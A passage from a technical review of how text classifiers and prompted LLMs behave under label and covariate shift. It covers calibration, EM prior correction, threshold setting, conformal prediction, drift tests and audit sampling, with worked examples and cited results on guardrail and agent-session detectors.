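where z(k) is the logit of class k. The developer picks the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on held-out labelled source texts. A T above 1 pulls the scores together. With two classes and T = 2, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.75.

A score of 0.50 stays at 0.50 whatever T is, so temperature scaling can't correct a preference for one class. Alexandari and colleagues found that it often left the average predictions systematically different from the true class frequencies. Bias-corrected temperature scaling adds a learned number b(k) for each class:

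p(k) = exp(z(k)/T + b(k)) / Σ exp(z(j)/T + b(j)).

If the positive class gets a bias of −0.5 relative to the negative class and the temperature T is 2, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.65 and a score of 0.50 becomes 0.38.

The choice of source frequencies in step 1 also matters. Suppose complaints make up 10% of the source messages but the classifier's average complaint score there is 0.20. If the bank starts EM from the true 10% and runs it on more messages of the same kind, the first round moves the estimate to 20% and later rounds push it higher, even though complaints are no more common than before. Alexandari and colleagues prove that, with no shift and enough data, EM stays at its starting value only if that value is the classifier's average prediction. They therefore calibrate the classifier first, average its calibrated scores over held-out source texts, and use those averages as the source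 frequencies.

With this recipe, EM outperformed black-box shift estimation and a regularised version of it in experiments on handwritten digits, small photographs and retinal scans. Zhang and colleagues describe a method with weaker calibration requirements, which starts from the most confident predictions and then updates the rest one at a time. It beat EM on two image datasets, but it relies on nearly all of the most confident predictions being correct, which would not be true for Jev on HateXplain.

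### The implicit prior of a prompted model

A prompted model has no training frequencies for the task, so there is nothing obvious to put in the denominator of the prior-ratio rule. Iqbal and colleagues use what they call the implicit prior, the model's average prediction over a set of source texts:

implicit prior of class y = (1/n) × Σ p(y | text i).

Adding a small constant keeps the estimated prior above zero for a class the model never predicts. The texts used for the estimate need no labels, but they must come from before the shift.

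EM with the implicit prior averages the model's outputs over source texts, rather than over the target batch as batch calibration does, and treats any later change in that average as a change in class frequencies.

If a model's scores are calibrated on the source data, their average equals the true class frequencies, but scores with the right average aren't necessarily calibrated. A model that gave every message a complaint score of 0.10 would have the right average for the bank before the outage. Its scores would be the same after the outage, so EM would never move the estimate from 10%. EM with the implicit prior is therefore not guaranteed to find the new frequencies when the model is miscalibrated, and Iqbal and colleagues treat it as an empirical correction that has to be validated in tests.

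The implicit prior can be far from the true class frequencies. On FPB, a dataset of financial news sentences, Jev's implicit prior for "neutral" was 41%, but 59.5% of the sentences were neutral. On HateXplain, the three typed decision models had implicit priors of 44% to 58% for hate speech, which made up 31% of the posts.

On HateXplain under simulated shift, EM with the true source frequencies made Jev's calibration worse. Calibration error was 0.271 without correction, 0.254 after EM with the implicit prior and 0.352 after EM with the true source frequencies. The cause is the same as in the complaint example. Jev over-predicts hate speech with or without a shift, and EM started from the true frequencies treats this over-prediction as a rise in hate speech.

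### How much label shift hurts, and how much correction helps

Iqbal and colleagues simulated label shift by drawing random class frequencies and resampling the labelled test sets to match. A parameter controls how much the draws differ from the training frequencies, and the main tests used a moderate setting with 50 fixed draws. Resampling alone raises measured calibration error by up to 1.4 points, so they compared each shifted sample with one resampled at the original frequencies.

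The confirmatory analysis consisted of 35 tests fixed in advance. Twenty concern whether a vendor's general training for classification improves a model. The other fifteen are three tests repeated on each of the five datasets. The first two compare Jev with a fine-tuned DeBERTa, testing whether Jev's calibration error grows more under shift and whether its error rate above a fixed confidence threshold grows more. The third tests whether EM with the implicit prior reduces Jev's calibration error. Four of these fifteen were significant after correction for the number of tests.

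The table covers the first question, in points of calibration error. A positive difference means that Jev got worse by more than DeBERTa did.

| Dataset | Difference, 50 planned shifts | Difference, 2,000 shifts | Jev's increase, strong shift | DeBERTa's increase, strong shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPB | +1.7 | +0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| HateXplain | −0.8 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| TREC-6 | +1.0 | +1.0 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
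| HWU64 | +0.1 | +0.1 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| CLINC150 | +0.1 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Only the 1.7-point difference on FPB was significant, and it is unreliable for two reasons. It shrank to 0.4 points when Iqbal and colleagues averaged over 2,000 draws, and they had used the FPB test set in early checks of their code. The error rate above the threshold followed the same pattern, with a significant difference of 2.5 points on FPB that fell to 0.5 over the 2,000 draws.

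Strong shift hurt Jev more than DeBERTa on every dataset, but this doesn't mean that prompted models are generally more fragile than trained ones. On HateXplain, calibration error rose more for the trained word-frequency classifier (3.3 points) than for Jev.

A shift can also do much more harm in a single draw than it does on average. Iqbal and colleagues set each model's confidence threshold so that it accepted 80% of the unshifted development texts. Under moderate shift, the error rate among Jev's accepted texts on HateXplain hardly changed on average, but it rose by as much as 22 points in a single draw. For Qwen3.5-4B on FPB, the worst draw raised it by 35 points. A bank dealing with one outage faces the equivalent of one draw rather than the average of 200, so the spread matters more to it than the mean.

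The next table shows Jev's calibration error under moderate shift after different corrections, averaged over 200 draws.

| Correction | FPB | HateXplain | TREC-6 | HWU64 | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.107 | 0.271 | 0.059 | 0.044 | 0.009 |
| EM with the implicit prior | 0.089 | 0.254 | 0.049 | 0.044 | 0.008 |
| Prior-ratio rule with the true new frequencies | 0.063 | 0.183 | 0.046 | 0.037 | 0.007 |
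| Temperature scaling | 0.054 | 0.100 | 0.059 | 0.036 | 0.010 |
| Bias-corrected temperature scaling, then EM | 0.038 | 0.071 | 0.037 | 0.026 | 0.008 |
| Empty-input correction | 0.472 | 0.417 | 0.061 | 0.080 | 0.014 |

EM without labels lowered the error slightly in the planned tests, by 2.7 points on FPB and 1.8 on HateXplain, and both results were significant. The error also fell with five other sets of 50 draws. When there was no shift, EM barely changed Jev's scores on these two datasets, so the gain seems to come from correcting the shift.

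The third row shows why the gain is so small. On HateXplain, even correcting with the true new frequencies leaves an error of 0.183, because most of Jev's error there was present before any shift (0.279 on the original test set) and no estimate of class frequencies can remove it. Recalibrating on labelled source data and then running EM reduces the error to 0.071.

That recalibration used the whole labelled development set, which is 1,921 posts for HateXplain. With that many labels, a developer would do better to train DeBERTa, which overtook Jev on this dataset with 250 or fewer. Recalibrating makes more sense when labels are scarce. Bias-corrected temperature scaling fits only a temperature and one number per class, so far fewer labels might be enough on a three-class task, though Iqbal and colleagues didn't vary the number of labels.

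Bias-corrected temperature scaling followed by EM also isn't always worth doing. On CLINC150, where calibration was already good, it raised Nimble-9B's error from 0.011 to 0.017.

### The harm from empty inputs

Dividing by the scores on an empty input was the worst option in the table. It also lowered macro-F1 on FPB and HateXplain for all five models used without task training, by 7.6 to 27.0 points. Jev fell from 0.752 to 0.482 on FPB and from 0.514 to 0.368 on HateXplain. Running EM afterwards didn't reverse these losses.

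Jev is an extreme case because, on an empty input, it assigns almost all its probability to one option and sometimes exactly zero to others, so the weights for different labels can differ by a factor of up to a million. Scores also fell for models without this problem. Tev1-4B, an open typed decision model built on Qwen3.5-4B, dropped from 0.735 to 0.602 on FPB.

On the other three datasets, the correction mostly changed macro-F1 by less than 3 points in either direction, and it helped slightly in a few cases, such as Qwen3.5-9B on HWU64 (0.884 to 0.895). A model's answers to prompts with nothing to classify seem to be a poor indicator of its label bias on financial news or hate speech.

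### When the text and the frequencies change together

All these tests change only the class frequencies, and Iqbal and colleagues accept that this makes their results an optimistic case for prior correction.

In the bank's case the complaints themselves changed, with outages rising from 5% to 75% of them. Suppose the classifier catches 50% of outage complaints and 82% of all others. Its overall recall then drops from about 80% to 58%. If 40% of messages are complaints, the classifier flags 26% of messages, and inverting the confusion matrix gives an estimate of 28%. This error is larger than the error from counting flags before recall dropped, and the bank cannot detect it from the calculation.

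Unlabelled text can't show which kind of shift has happened. If the earlier calibrated classifier, with scores of 0.80 and 0.20, gives 38% of target texts the higher score, prevalence is 30% under label shift. Under covariate shift, the scores stay calibrated, so prevalence is the average score, 0.38 × 0.80 + 0.62 × 0.20, or 43%. Whichever shift has happened, EM would report 30% and averaging the scores would report 43%.

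Averaging works under covariate shift only if the scores keep their meaning, and a summary of the text may not keep its meaning even when the correct label for each full text stays the same. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) shows that replacing the input with something simpler is not safe in general. The bank's flag is one such simplification. The share of flagged messages that are complaints can change with the mix of messages.

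There is little evidence on how often this matters for text. González and colleagues tested several methods for estimating the frequencies of two classes under different simulated shifts. Many methods that work well under label shift were not robust to other shifts, and no method was robust to all of them.

*RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) is the largest study of mixed shifts. It took 14 datasets whose parts differ naturally, for example by hospital or by year, and also changed the class frequencies, giving 560 pairs of source and target data. It tested 13 existing methods that adapt a classifier using unlabelled target data. When class frequencies changed severely, these methods often did worse than a classifier with no adaptation.

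Garg and colleagues then added two steps to each method. During training, they balanced the classes in both the source and target data, using the model's own predictions as labels for the target data. After training, they estimated the target class frequencies and applied the prior-ratio rule. These steps often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 points when the frequencies had changed a lot, and changed it by less than half a point when they had not. Correcting for frequencies can therefore help even when the examples within each class have also changed somewhat. However, only one of the 14 datasets was text (the CivilComments toxicity data, split by demographic group), and the benchmark deliberately covers only moderate changes within each class.

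Some newer methods model both changes at once. In *Should Bias be Eliminated?*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) train a separate predictor for each source environment, infer from the input which environment it resembles, and weight the predictors accordingly. They also learn the class frequencies, because an earlier method that held them constant fails when the frequencies shift. They work with images, and their approach needs training data from several environments. A similar system for text could learn that outage days bring more complaints and different ones, but only if the bank had labelled messages from earlier outages.

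A developer who suspects that the text has changed should label a random sample of the target texts. With 200 labels, the standard error of the prevalence is a little over 3 points, small enough to distinguish 30% from 43%. If the sample agrees with the EM estimate, that gives some support to the correction, though two errors could still cancel. If it disagrees, the developer can use the sample's frequencies, but the prior-ratio rule will still misjudge individual texts, as it did with the fee and outage complaints. The developer should then recalibrate or retrain on target labels. For a class at 2%, 200 random labels would contain about four positives, too few to recalibrate or retrain.

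## Setting thresholds and checking the classifier in use

A classifier still needs a threshold to turn a corrected score into a decision. Developers often set this threshold once, on source data, and keep it while the texts and sometimes the model change.

### Costs, reviewers and false-positive budgets

If the scores are calibrated, the threshold follows from the costs of the two kinds of error. Let a be the cost of a false alarm and m the cost of a miss. For a text with score p, flagging has an expected cost of (1 − p)a and not flagging has an expected cost of pm, so flagging is cheaper when

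p > a / (a + m).

If a missed complaint costs the bank nine times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1. Class frequencies affect the scores but not the threshold, so after label shift the bank should update the scores with the prior-ratio rule and keep the threshold at 0.1.

Without calibrated scores, a developer can measure recall R and the false-positive rate F at many thresholds on labelled data, and pick the threshold with the lowest average cost per text:

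π(1 − R)m + (1 − π)Fa,

where π is the prevalence expected in use. The logistic regression that Abbasi and colleagues tested on agent sessions raises about twelve false alerts for every true one at 2% prevalence. By this formula, using it at that threshold beats flagging nothing only if a missed attack costs more than twelve times as much as a false alert.

Many teams can't estimate the harm from a missed attack, but they know how many alerts they can read. The table shows the workload for 1,000 sessions, 20 of which were attacked.

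| Detector | Alerts to read | Attacked sessions found |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network on tool sequence | 58 | 13.6 |
| Logistic regression on tool use | 203 | 15.4 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 233 | 16.9 |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 324 | 17.5 |

A team that can read 60 alerts per 1,000 sessions could use the neural network at its current threshold. To use the logistic regression, the team would have to raise the threshold to the score that only 6% of recent sessions exceed, which would lower recall.

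A third option is to fix the false-positive rate. For a rate of 1%, the threshold is the 99th percentile of the scores of harmless texts. Tehabsim and colleagues set their curated thresholds this way on 200 harmless prompts. With 200 prompts, only two lie above a 1% threshold, so the actual rate has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points even without distribution shift.

All three methods need scores that vary. The 2026 paper *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* tested a guardrail for text and images that reasons before giving its verdict, and found that 99.8% of the guardrail's scores were at zero or one. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the guardrail kept only about a tenth of its recall.

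### When the threshold fails but the ranking holds

If every score rises by the same amount, AUROC doesn't change, but more harmless texts cross the threshold. Suppose the scores of harmless texts follow a normal distribution and the threshold flags 1% of them. If all scores rise by 1.3 standard deviations, the same threshold flags 15%.

Updating the underlying LLM can greatly change a classifier's false-positive rate, even when the threshold stays the same. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes for harmful prompts, set a threshold for a 1% false-positive rate, and then replaced the LLM with an updated version while keeping the prompts the same. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, but AUROC never changed by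 more than 0.0058.

Abbasi and colleagues found a similar failure when the data changed. They hid a growing share of the tool names in their test sessions, as if the agents had started using tools the detectors had never seen.

| | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, none known | False-positive rate, all known | False-positive rate, none known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.879 | 0.787 | 0.192 | 0.657 |
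| Neural network | 0.936 | 0.674 | 0.045 | 0.737 |

The logistic regression still ranks sessions fairly well, but its fixed threshold now flags two thirds of the harmless ones. At 2% prevalence, its precision could be at most 3%, even with perfect recall.

The cause is that training never covered sessions with no familiar tools. In these sessions, all the tool counts are zero, which adds the same amount to every session's logit. In a related test that held out one domain at a time, such as banking or coding, with all its tools, this amount was 1.65 to 1.90. Tool counts added that much to the logit in only 11% to 15% of training sessions.

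Training can prevent some of this. When Abbasi and colleagues randomly replaced a fifth of the tool names with an "unknown" marker during training, the neural network's false-positive rate stayed between 5% and 7% however many names they hid. A detector that reads the text of each step has no untrained input, but it also failed at its fixed threshold. Its false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to between 5% and 11% in three held-out domains, and its recall fell to 35% and 62% in the other two.

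### Resetting the threshold

If only the model has changed, the developer can reset the threshold without new labels by running the stored harmless texts through the new model and taking the 99th percentile of their scores. In the nine comparisons of their first phase, Shire and Kim used this method to bring the average false-positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. They also describe concurrent work in which such a reset succeeded only when the harmless prompts came from the population on which the threshold had been validated.

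When incoming texts have changed, stored texts no longer represent them. An alternative is to move the threshold until the classifier flags the same share of new texts as before. This can reduce false positives, but it cannot correct a worse ranking of the texts. Abbasi and colleagues tried this with 200 unlabelled sessions in their held-out domains. The logistic regression's false-positive rate, which had been between 50% and 72%, fell to an average of 22% to 31%. The neural network's recall at 2% prevalence fell to between 12% and 27% because its ranking had also become worse.

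Matching the old alert rate also hides a real change in prevalence. The bank's classifier flagged 125 of 1,000 messages before the outage and 350 after it, mostly because there were more complaints. If the bank raised the threshold to flag only 125 again, the classifier would find at most 125 of the 400 complaints, and recall would fall from 80% to 31% or less while the dashboard showed a steady alert rate.

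A threshold based only on negatives avoids this, because the false-positive rate doesn't depend on how many positives arrive. To set it on new texts, a developer only needs to identify the negatives among the highest-scoring ones, which takes few labels. Suppose 20 of 1,000 recent texts are positive and the target false-positive rate is 1%. About ten of the 980 negatives should score above the threshold. The developer labels texts from the highest score down and sets the threshold at the tenth negative, which takes at most 30 labels. The resulting false-positive rate has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points.

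A classifier can still miss many positive cases after its threshold is reset. When Tehabsim and colleagues reset thresholds on prompts from real users, false-positive rates came closer to their targets, but the detectors caught few attacks of some kinds despite a high AUROC.

### Sending uncertain texts to a person

With abstention, the classifier labels only the texts it is confident about and sends the rest to a person. If a review costs r and an error costs e, an automatic decision is cheaper when confidence exceeds 1 − r/e. If a review costs £1 and an error costs £10, the cut-off is 90%.

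A cut-off set on development data can overload reviewers when the data change. Pham and colleagues trained a version of their guardrail without the calibration loss and set its cut-off so that it decided at least 80% of the development texts. On three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats, it decided only 34% to 42%, so reviewers who had planned for at most 20% of the texts would get 58% to 66%.

Conformal prediction is a related method that returns a set of labels instead of one, and promises that the set contains the correct label with a chosen probability, such as 90%. In its simplest form:

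1. Take n labelled texts that played no part in training, and compute 1 − p for each, where p is the score of the correct class.
2. Sort these values and let q be the one in place 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
3. For a new text, return every class whose score is at least 1 − q.

With 99 labelled texts, q is the 90th smallest value. If q is 0.83, the set contains every class with a score of at least 0.17. If the set contains only one class, the system can assign it automatically, and a person can choose among the classes in a larger set.

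The guarantee holds because the new text's value is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being in the first 90. This requires exchangeability, meaning every ordering of the labelled texts and the new one is equally probable. The scores don't have to be calibrated, but a distribution shift generally breaks exchangeability.

Changing how the model runs can be enough to break the conformal guarantee. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small LLMs on a fixed set of multiple-choice questions, varying only the temperature and the numerical precision of the weights. When both settings matched those used to compute q, the prediction sets contained the right answer 90.2% of the time. When they differed, the average was 63.9%. In other configurations the loss was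 mild, and sometimes the sets contained the right answer more often than guaranteed.

Label shift also breaks the coverage guarantee, which holds on average over all classes and not for each class. Suppose the bank's sets contain the right label for 98% of other messages but only 18% of complaints. If complaints rise from 10% to 40% of messages, average coverage falls from 90% to 66%. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) confirmed this kind of failure by resampling a test set to new class frequencies. Using a separate q for each class solves the problem under pure label shift, because the distribution of scores within each class stays the same.

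If the texts change, reweighting the labelled texts by their similarity to the new ones can help. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) found that this improved coverage on multiple-choice questions, given enough unlabelled target prompts. But *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that if the shift can take any form, source labels and unlabelled target texts aren't enough to determine how often the prediction sets will contain the correct label for texts in each class.

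In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared these methods on LLM classifiers. They fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on four tasks and tested them on nine shifted datasets with three seeds, or 27 tests per model. They aimed for an error rate of at most 10% among the texts the model decided. For the two confidence rules, they chose the cut-off on labelled data from the training tasks and two other datasets, using an upper confidence bound on the error rate.

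| Model | Rule for deciding automatically | Texts decided | Errors among them | Tests above 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Highest class score | 43.4% | 16.0% | 15 of 27 |
| 0.6B | Learned risk score | 37.9% | 6.4% | 5 of 27 |
| 0.6B | Conformal set with one label | 53.6% | 24.5% | 14 of 27 |
| 4B | Highest class score | 55.5% | 7.7% | 5 of 27 |
| 4B | Learned risk score | 55.8% | 4.8% | 3 of 27 |
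| 4B | Conformal set with one label | 73.8% | 12.1% | 9 of 27 |

The learned risk score is a logistic regression that also uses the gap between the top two classes and the number of classes. Saeed and colleagues suggest that it does better because the same class score means something different when there are 4 classes than when there are 77. Conformal sets are at a disadvantage in this comparison because they guarantee only that the set contains the correct label 90% of the time, not that single-label answers are right that often.

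None of these rules can catch an error that the model makes with high confidence. On bank customers' requests and on financial tweets, the 0.6B model was wrong 30% to 60% of the time even in the 5% of decisions where it was most confident, so a stricter cut-off would not have made the remaining answers reliable. Conformal prediction fails in the same way, because a confident error produces a set that contains only a wrong label. When Saeed and colleagues removed the correct option from the list, their full system abstained on only about 40% of the texts.

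### Tests for drift

Reviewers see only the texts that reach them, so developers also monitor the whole stream. A drift test compares recent texts with a reference sample and raises an alarm if the difference is larger than chance would explain. For predicted labels, the usual choice is the chi-squared statistic,

Σ (observed count − expected count)² / expected count,

where the sum runs over the classes. If the bank normally flags 12.5% of messages, it expects 25 flags among 200. With 35 flags, the statistic is 10²/25 + 10²/175, or 4.6, which is above the 5% limit of 3.84 for two classes.

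Other tests track the model's confidence or how far a new text's embedding is from those of the nearest reference texts. Saeed and colleagues ran these tests on simulated streams in which the data changed after 200 texts. The table shows how often each test raised an alarm for the 4B model.

| What the test tracks | New domain | Requests outside the known classes | New class frequencies | Altered list of options | False alarms without a shift |
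|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class score | 97% | 94% | 0% | 8% | 5% |
| Embedding distance | 98% | 98% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Predicted labels | 94% | 98% | 99% | 64% | 10% |

Only the test on predicted labels detected a change in class frequencies, after about 36 texts on average. The changes were large, with the most common class 10 or 100 times as common as the rarest. The test also raised an alarm when the text changed, so an alarm alone does not indicate label shift.

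The embedding test missed the new frequencies because each text still resembled some of the reference texts. A test that compares the average embedding of all texts could react to label shift, since the mix of texts changes. Measuring distance within each predicted class reduces this sensitivity to label shift. *LLM-as-classifier* (2025) recommends tracking how far the texts assigned to a class lie from that class's centre, alongside a chi-squared test on the labels. It also warns that a classifier forces texts on a new topic into the "least wrong" class.

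Drift tests miss failures that occur without a change in the texts. When RedNote changed its policy, a fifth of the collected posts needed a new label, but a drift test on the posts or the classifier's predictions would have found no difference. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, found only two sources that monitor this kind of change.

A monitoring check can also raise an alarm for an update that doesn't damage the threshold. Shire and Kim used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, on the scores of stored harmless prompts. It caught most of the damaging updates but also raised an alarm for 46% of the others. Estimating the false-positive rate at the threshold from the mean and spread of the same scores caught 92% of the damaging updates and raised an alarm for only 10% of the others. A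 rule based on changes in AUROC caught 2% of the damaging updates.

The size of a drift signal doesn't show how much harm the drift has done. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), standard tests detected the shift in all eight supply-chain tasks. The share of conformal sets containing the correct label fell by less than 1% in some tasks and more than 70% in others, and the strength of the signal had almost no correlation with the size of that drop.

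Testing for drift more often produces more false alarms. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run daily on independent samples, has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) found that the population stability index, a common measure of drift, gave frequent false alarms when batches had fewer than about 200 samples. Stricter limits reduced false alarms but also missed more real drift.

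### Estimating accuracy without labels

A drift test doesn't estimate the classifier's accuracy. The simplest estimate is the average confidence on the new texts, which is correct if the classifier is calibrated on them. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes average thresholded confidence, which needs less than full calibration. The developer chooses a confidence level so that the share of labelled source texts above it equals the classifier's accuracy on those texts. The share of new texts above that level is then the estimated accuracy on them. For example, if accuracy on the source texts is 90% and 90% of them have a confidence above 0.7, the level is 0.7. If 75% of the new texts exceed 0.7, the estimated accuracy is 75%. In tests on mostly image datasets, the method's estimates were two to four times as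 accurate as those of earlier methods.

Both estimates fail when the model is confidently wrong. Before any fine-tuning, the 4B model that Saeed and colleagues used had an accuracy of 91.1% on the original tasks and 55.4% on the bank customers' requests, with calibration errors of 0.084 and 0.400. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 99.5% on the original tasks and 95.4% on the requests, so estimated accuracy would fall by about 4 points while actual accuracy fell by about 36. Fine-tuning and temperature scaling cut the calibration error on the requests to 0.128, so an estimate could still be off by about 13 points.

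Another approach reweights labelled source texts so that they resemble the new ones, then measures accuracy on the weighted set. It assumes covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the correct label for a given input stays the same, so it would also fail to detect a new policy. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that most methods for estimating performance without labels assume that these labels stay the same.

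Class imbalance makes confidence-based performance estimates less useful. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) argues that they perform poorly on imbalanced medical images, and the arithmetic suggests the same for text. Suppose a classifier has found 160 positives and left 10,000 texts unflagged. If the unflagged texts have an average score of 0.001, the scores imply ten misses and a recall of 94%. If 1% of them are actually positive, there are 100 misses and recall is 62%. The estimate depends on whether the average score of 0.001 should have been 0.01, which is very hard to check without labels.

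### Audits with a small labelled sample

A developer can therefore hardly avoid labeling texts from the target, but can choose which ones to label. Checking flagged texts measures precision, but the texts have to come from the target stream because precision can differ greatly between streams. In *Prevalence Determines Precision*, Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) ran one detector of financial announcements on three pools of dates and checked every detection against official records. Its precision averaged 0.955 in the two pools where announcements were common, but was 0.183 in the third.

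To find misses, the audit also needs a random sample of unflagged texts. Let A be the number of flagged texts, P their precision, B the number of unflagged texts and u the share of them that are positive. Then

recall = AP / (AP + Bu).

Suppose a classifier flags 300 of 10,000 texts with a precision of 50%, which makes 150 true positives. The developer labels 300 of the 9,700 unflagged texts and finds one positive. That suggests about 32 misses and a recall of 82%, but the 95% interval for recall runs from 46% to 99%. Even if the developer had found no positives, as many as 1% of the unflagged texts could still be positive, which would mean 97 misses and a recall of 61%.

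The importance sampling described earlier makes better use of the labels. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that Pinterest runs every day to estimate the share of views that go to content violating a policy. The chance of drawing an item is proportional to

C × (s^γ + ε),

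where C is its number of views, s is a risk score from an existing classifier, γ sets how strongly the score counts, and ε is a small positive number. Without ε, an item with a score of zero could never enter the sample, and the audit would miss the classifier's most confident errors. The estimate then corrects for the unequal chances:

prevalence = Σ (C × Y / d) / Σ (C / d),

where the sums run over the sampled items, d is an item's chance of being drawn, and Y is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise.

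In production, using the score to choose the sample raised the share of violations in it by a factor of 6 to 11. A poor score makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. When Dobi and colleagues made the score much worse in a simulation, the interval became 63% wider, but the bias stayed below 0.3%. Relying too heavily on the score also makes the estimate less precise. Setting γ, which controls this reliance, to 1 made the interval 46% narrower than sampling by views alone. With γ = 4, violations made up a fifth of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with γ = 1 because a few items with very large weights dominated the estimate.

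An LLM labels the sampled items. In the earlier example, an LLM with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% reported a true prevalence of 0.1% as 0.19%. If its false-positive rate then rose to 0.2%, the reported figure would be 0.29%, about 50% higher, with no change in the content. Dobi and colleagues therefore treat a sudden rise as suspect, rerun the LLM on the same items, and ask experts to check the positives that affect the estimate most. They also have people label a random part of each sample to measure the LLM's error rates, and suggest correcting the estimate once the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the reported prevalence.

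Monitoring can also combine human and model labels over time to raise an alarm when a harmful change occurs. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) does this for a question-answering LLM, using a few human labels and many labels from a second model. The method detected harmful changes sooner and kept false alarms below the chosen limit of 15%. The advantage was larger when the second model was more accurate.

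### Telling label shift from changed text

These checks work best in a fixed order, because the cheap ones can rule out some causes before anyone labels a text.

1. **Score the stored source texts again.** If their scores have changed, the cause is the model, the prompt or the settings. Reset the threshold on the stored negatives, recompute any conformal q, and check recall on the stored positives.
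2. **Compare the predicted labels and the embedding distances within each predicted class with the reference.** A change in the labels alone suggests label shift, and larger distances suggest changed text.
3. **Label about 200 random recent texts, even if neither test has raised an alarm.** Pure label shift leaves recall and the false-positive rate unchanged, so a clear change in either one rules it out. If 2% of texts are positive, the sample has about 196 negatives. A rise in the false-positive rate from 1% to 5% would show up as about ten false flags instead of two.
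4. **Check recall on positives that the classifier did not select.** Four positives in a random sample are too few. The bank could use complaints that customers later repeated by phone, though these may not be typical.

Step 4 matters because the text can change in the positive class alone. In the earlier outage example, recall fell from 80% to 58% while the false-positive rate stayed at 5%, so someone checking only negatives could have mistaken the change for label shift.

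| Result of the checks | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted labels changed, but distances and both error rates did not | Label shift | Estimate the new frequencies, apply the prior-ratio rule, keep the threshold based on costs, and plan reviewers' time again |
| Error rates changed, but the ranking is still good on labelled target texts | Changed text, with a misplaced threshold | Set a new threshold on target negatives and recalibrate on target labels |
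| Error rates changed and the ranking is poor | Changed text that the classifier can't handle | Send these texts to people or to a prompted model that passes the same checks, and retrain on target labels |
| Texts look the same, but the correct labels differ from the old ones | Concept shift | Rewrite the definitions in the prompt, or relabel and retrain |

When both the text and the class frequencies have changed, the developer should first recalibrate or retrain the classifier on the new text, because label-free estimates of class frequencies assume that the text hasn't changed. The developer should then measure the class frequencies on a random labelled sample before setting the threshold.
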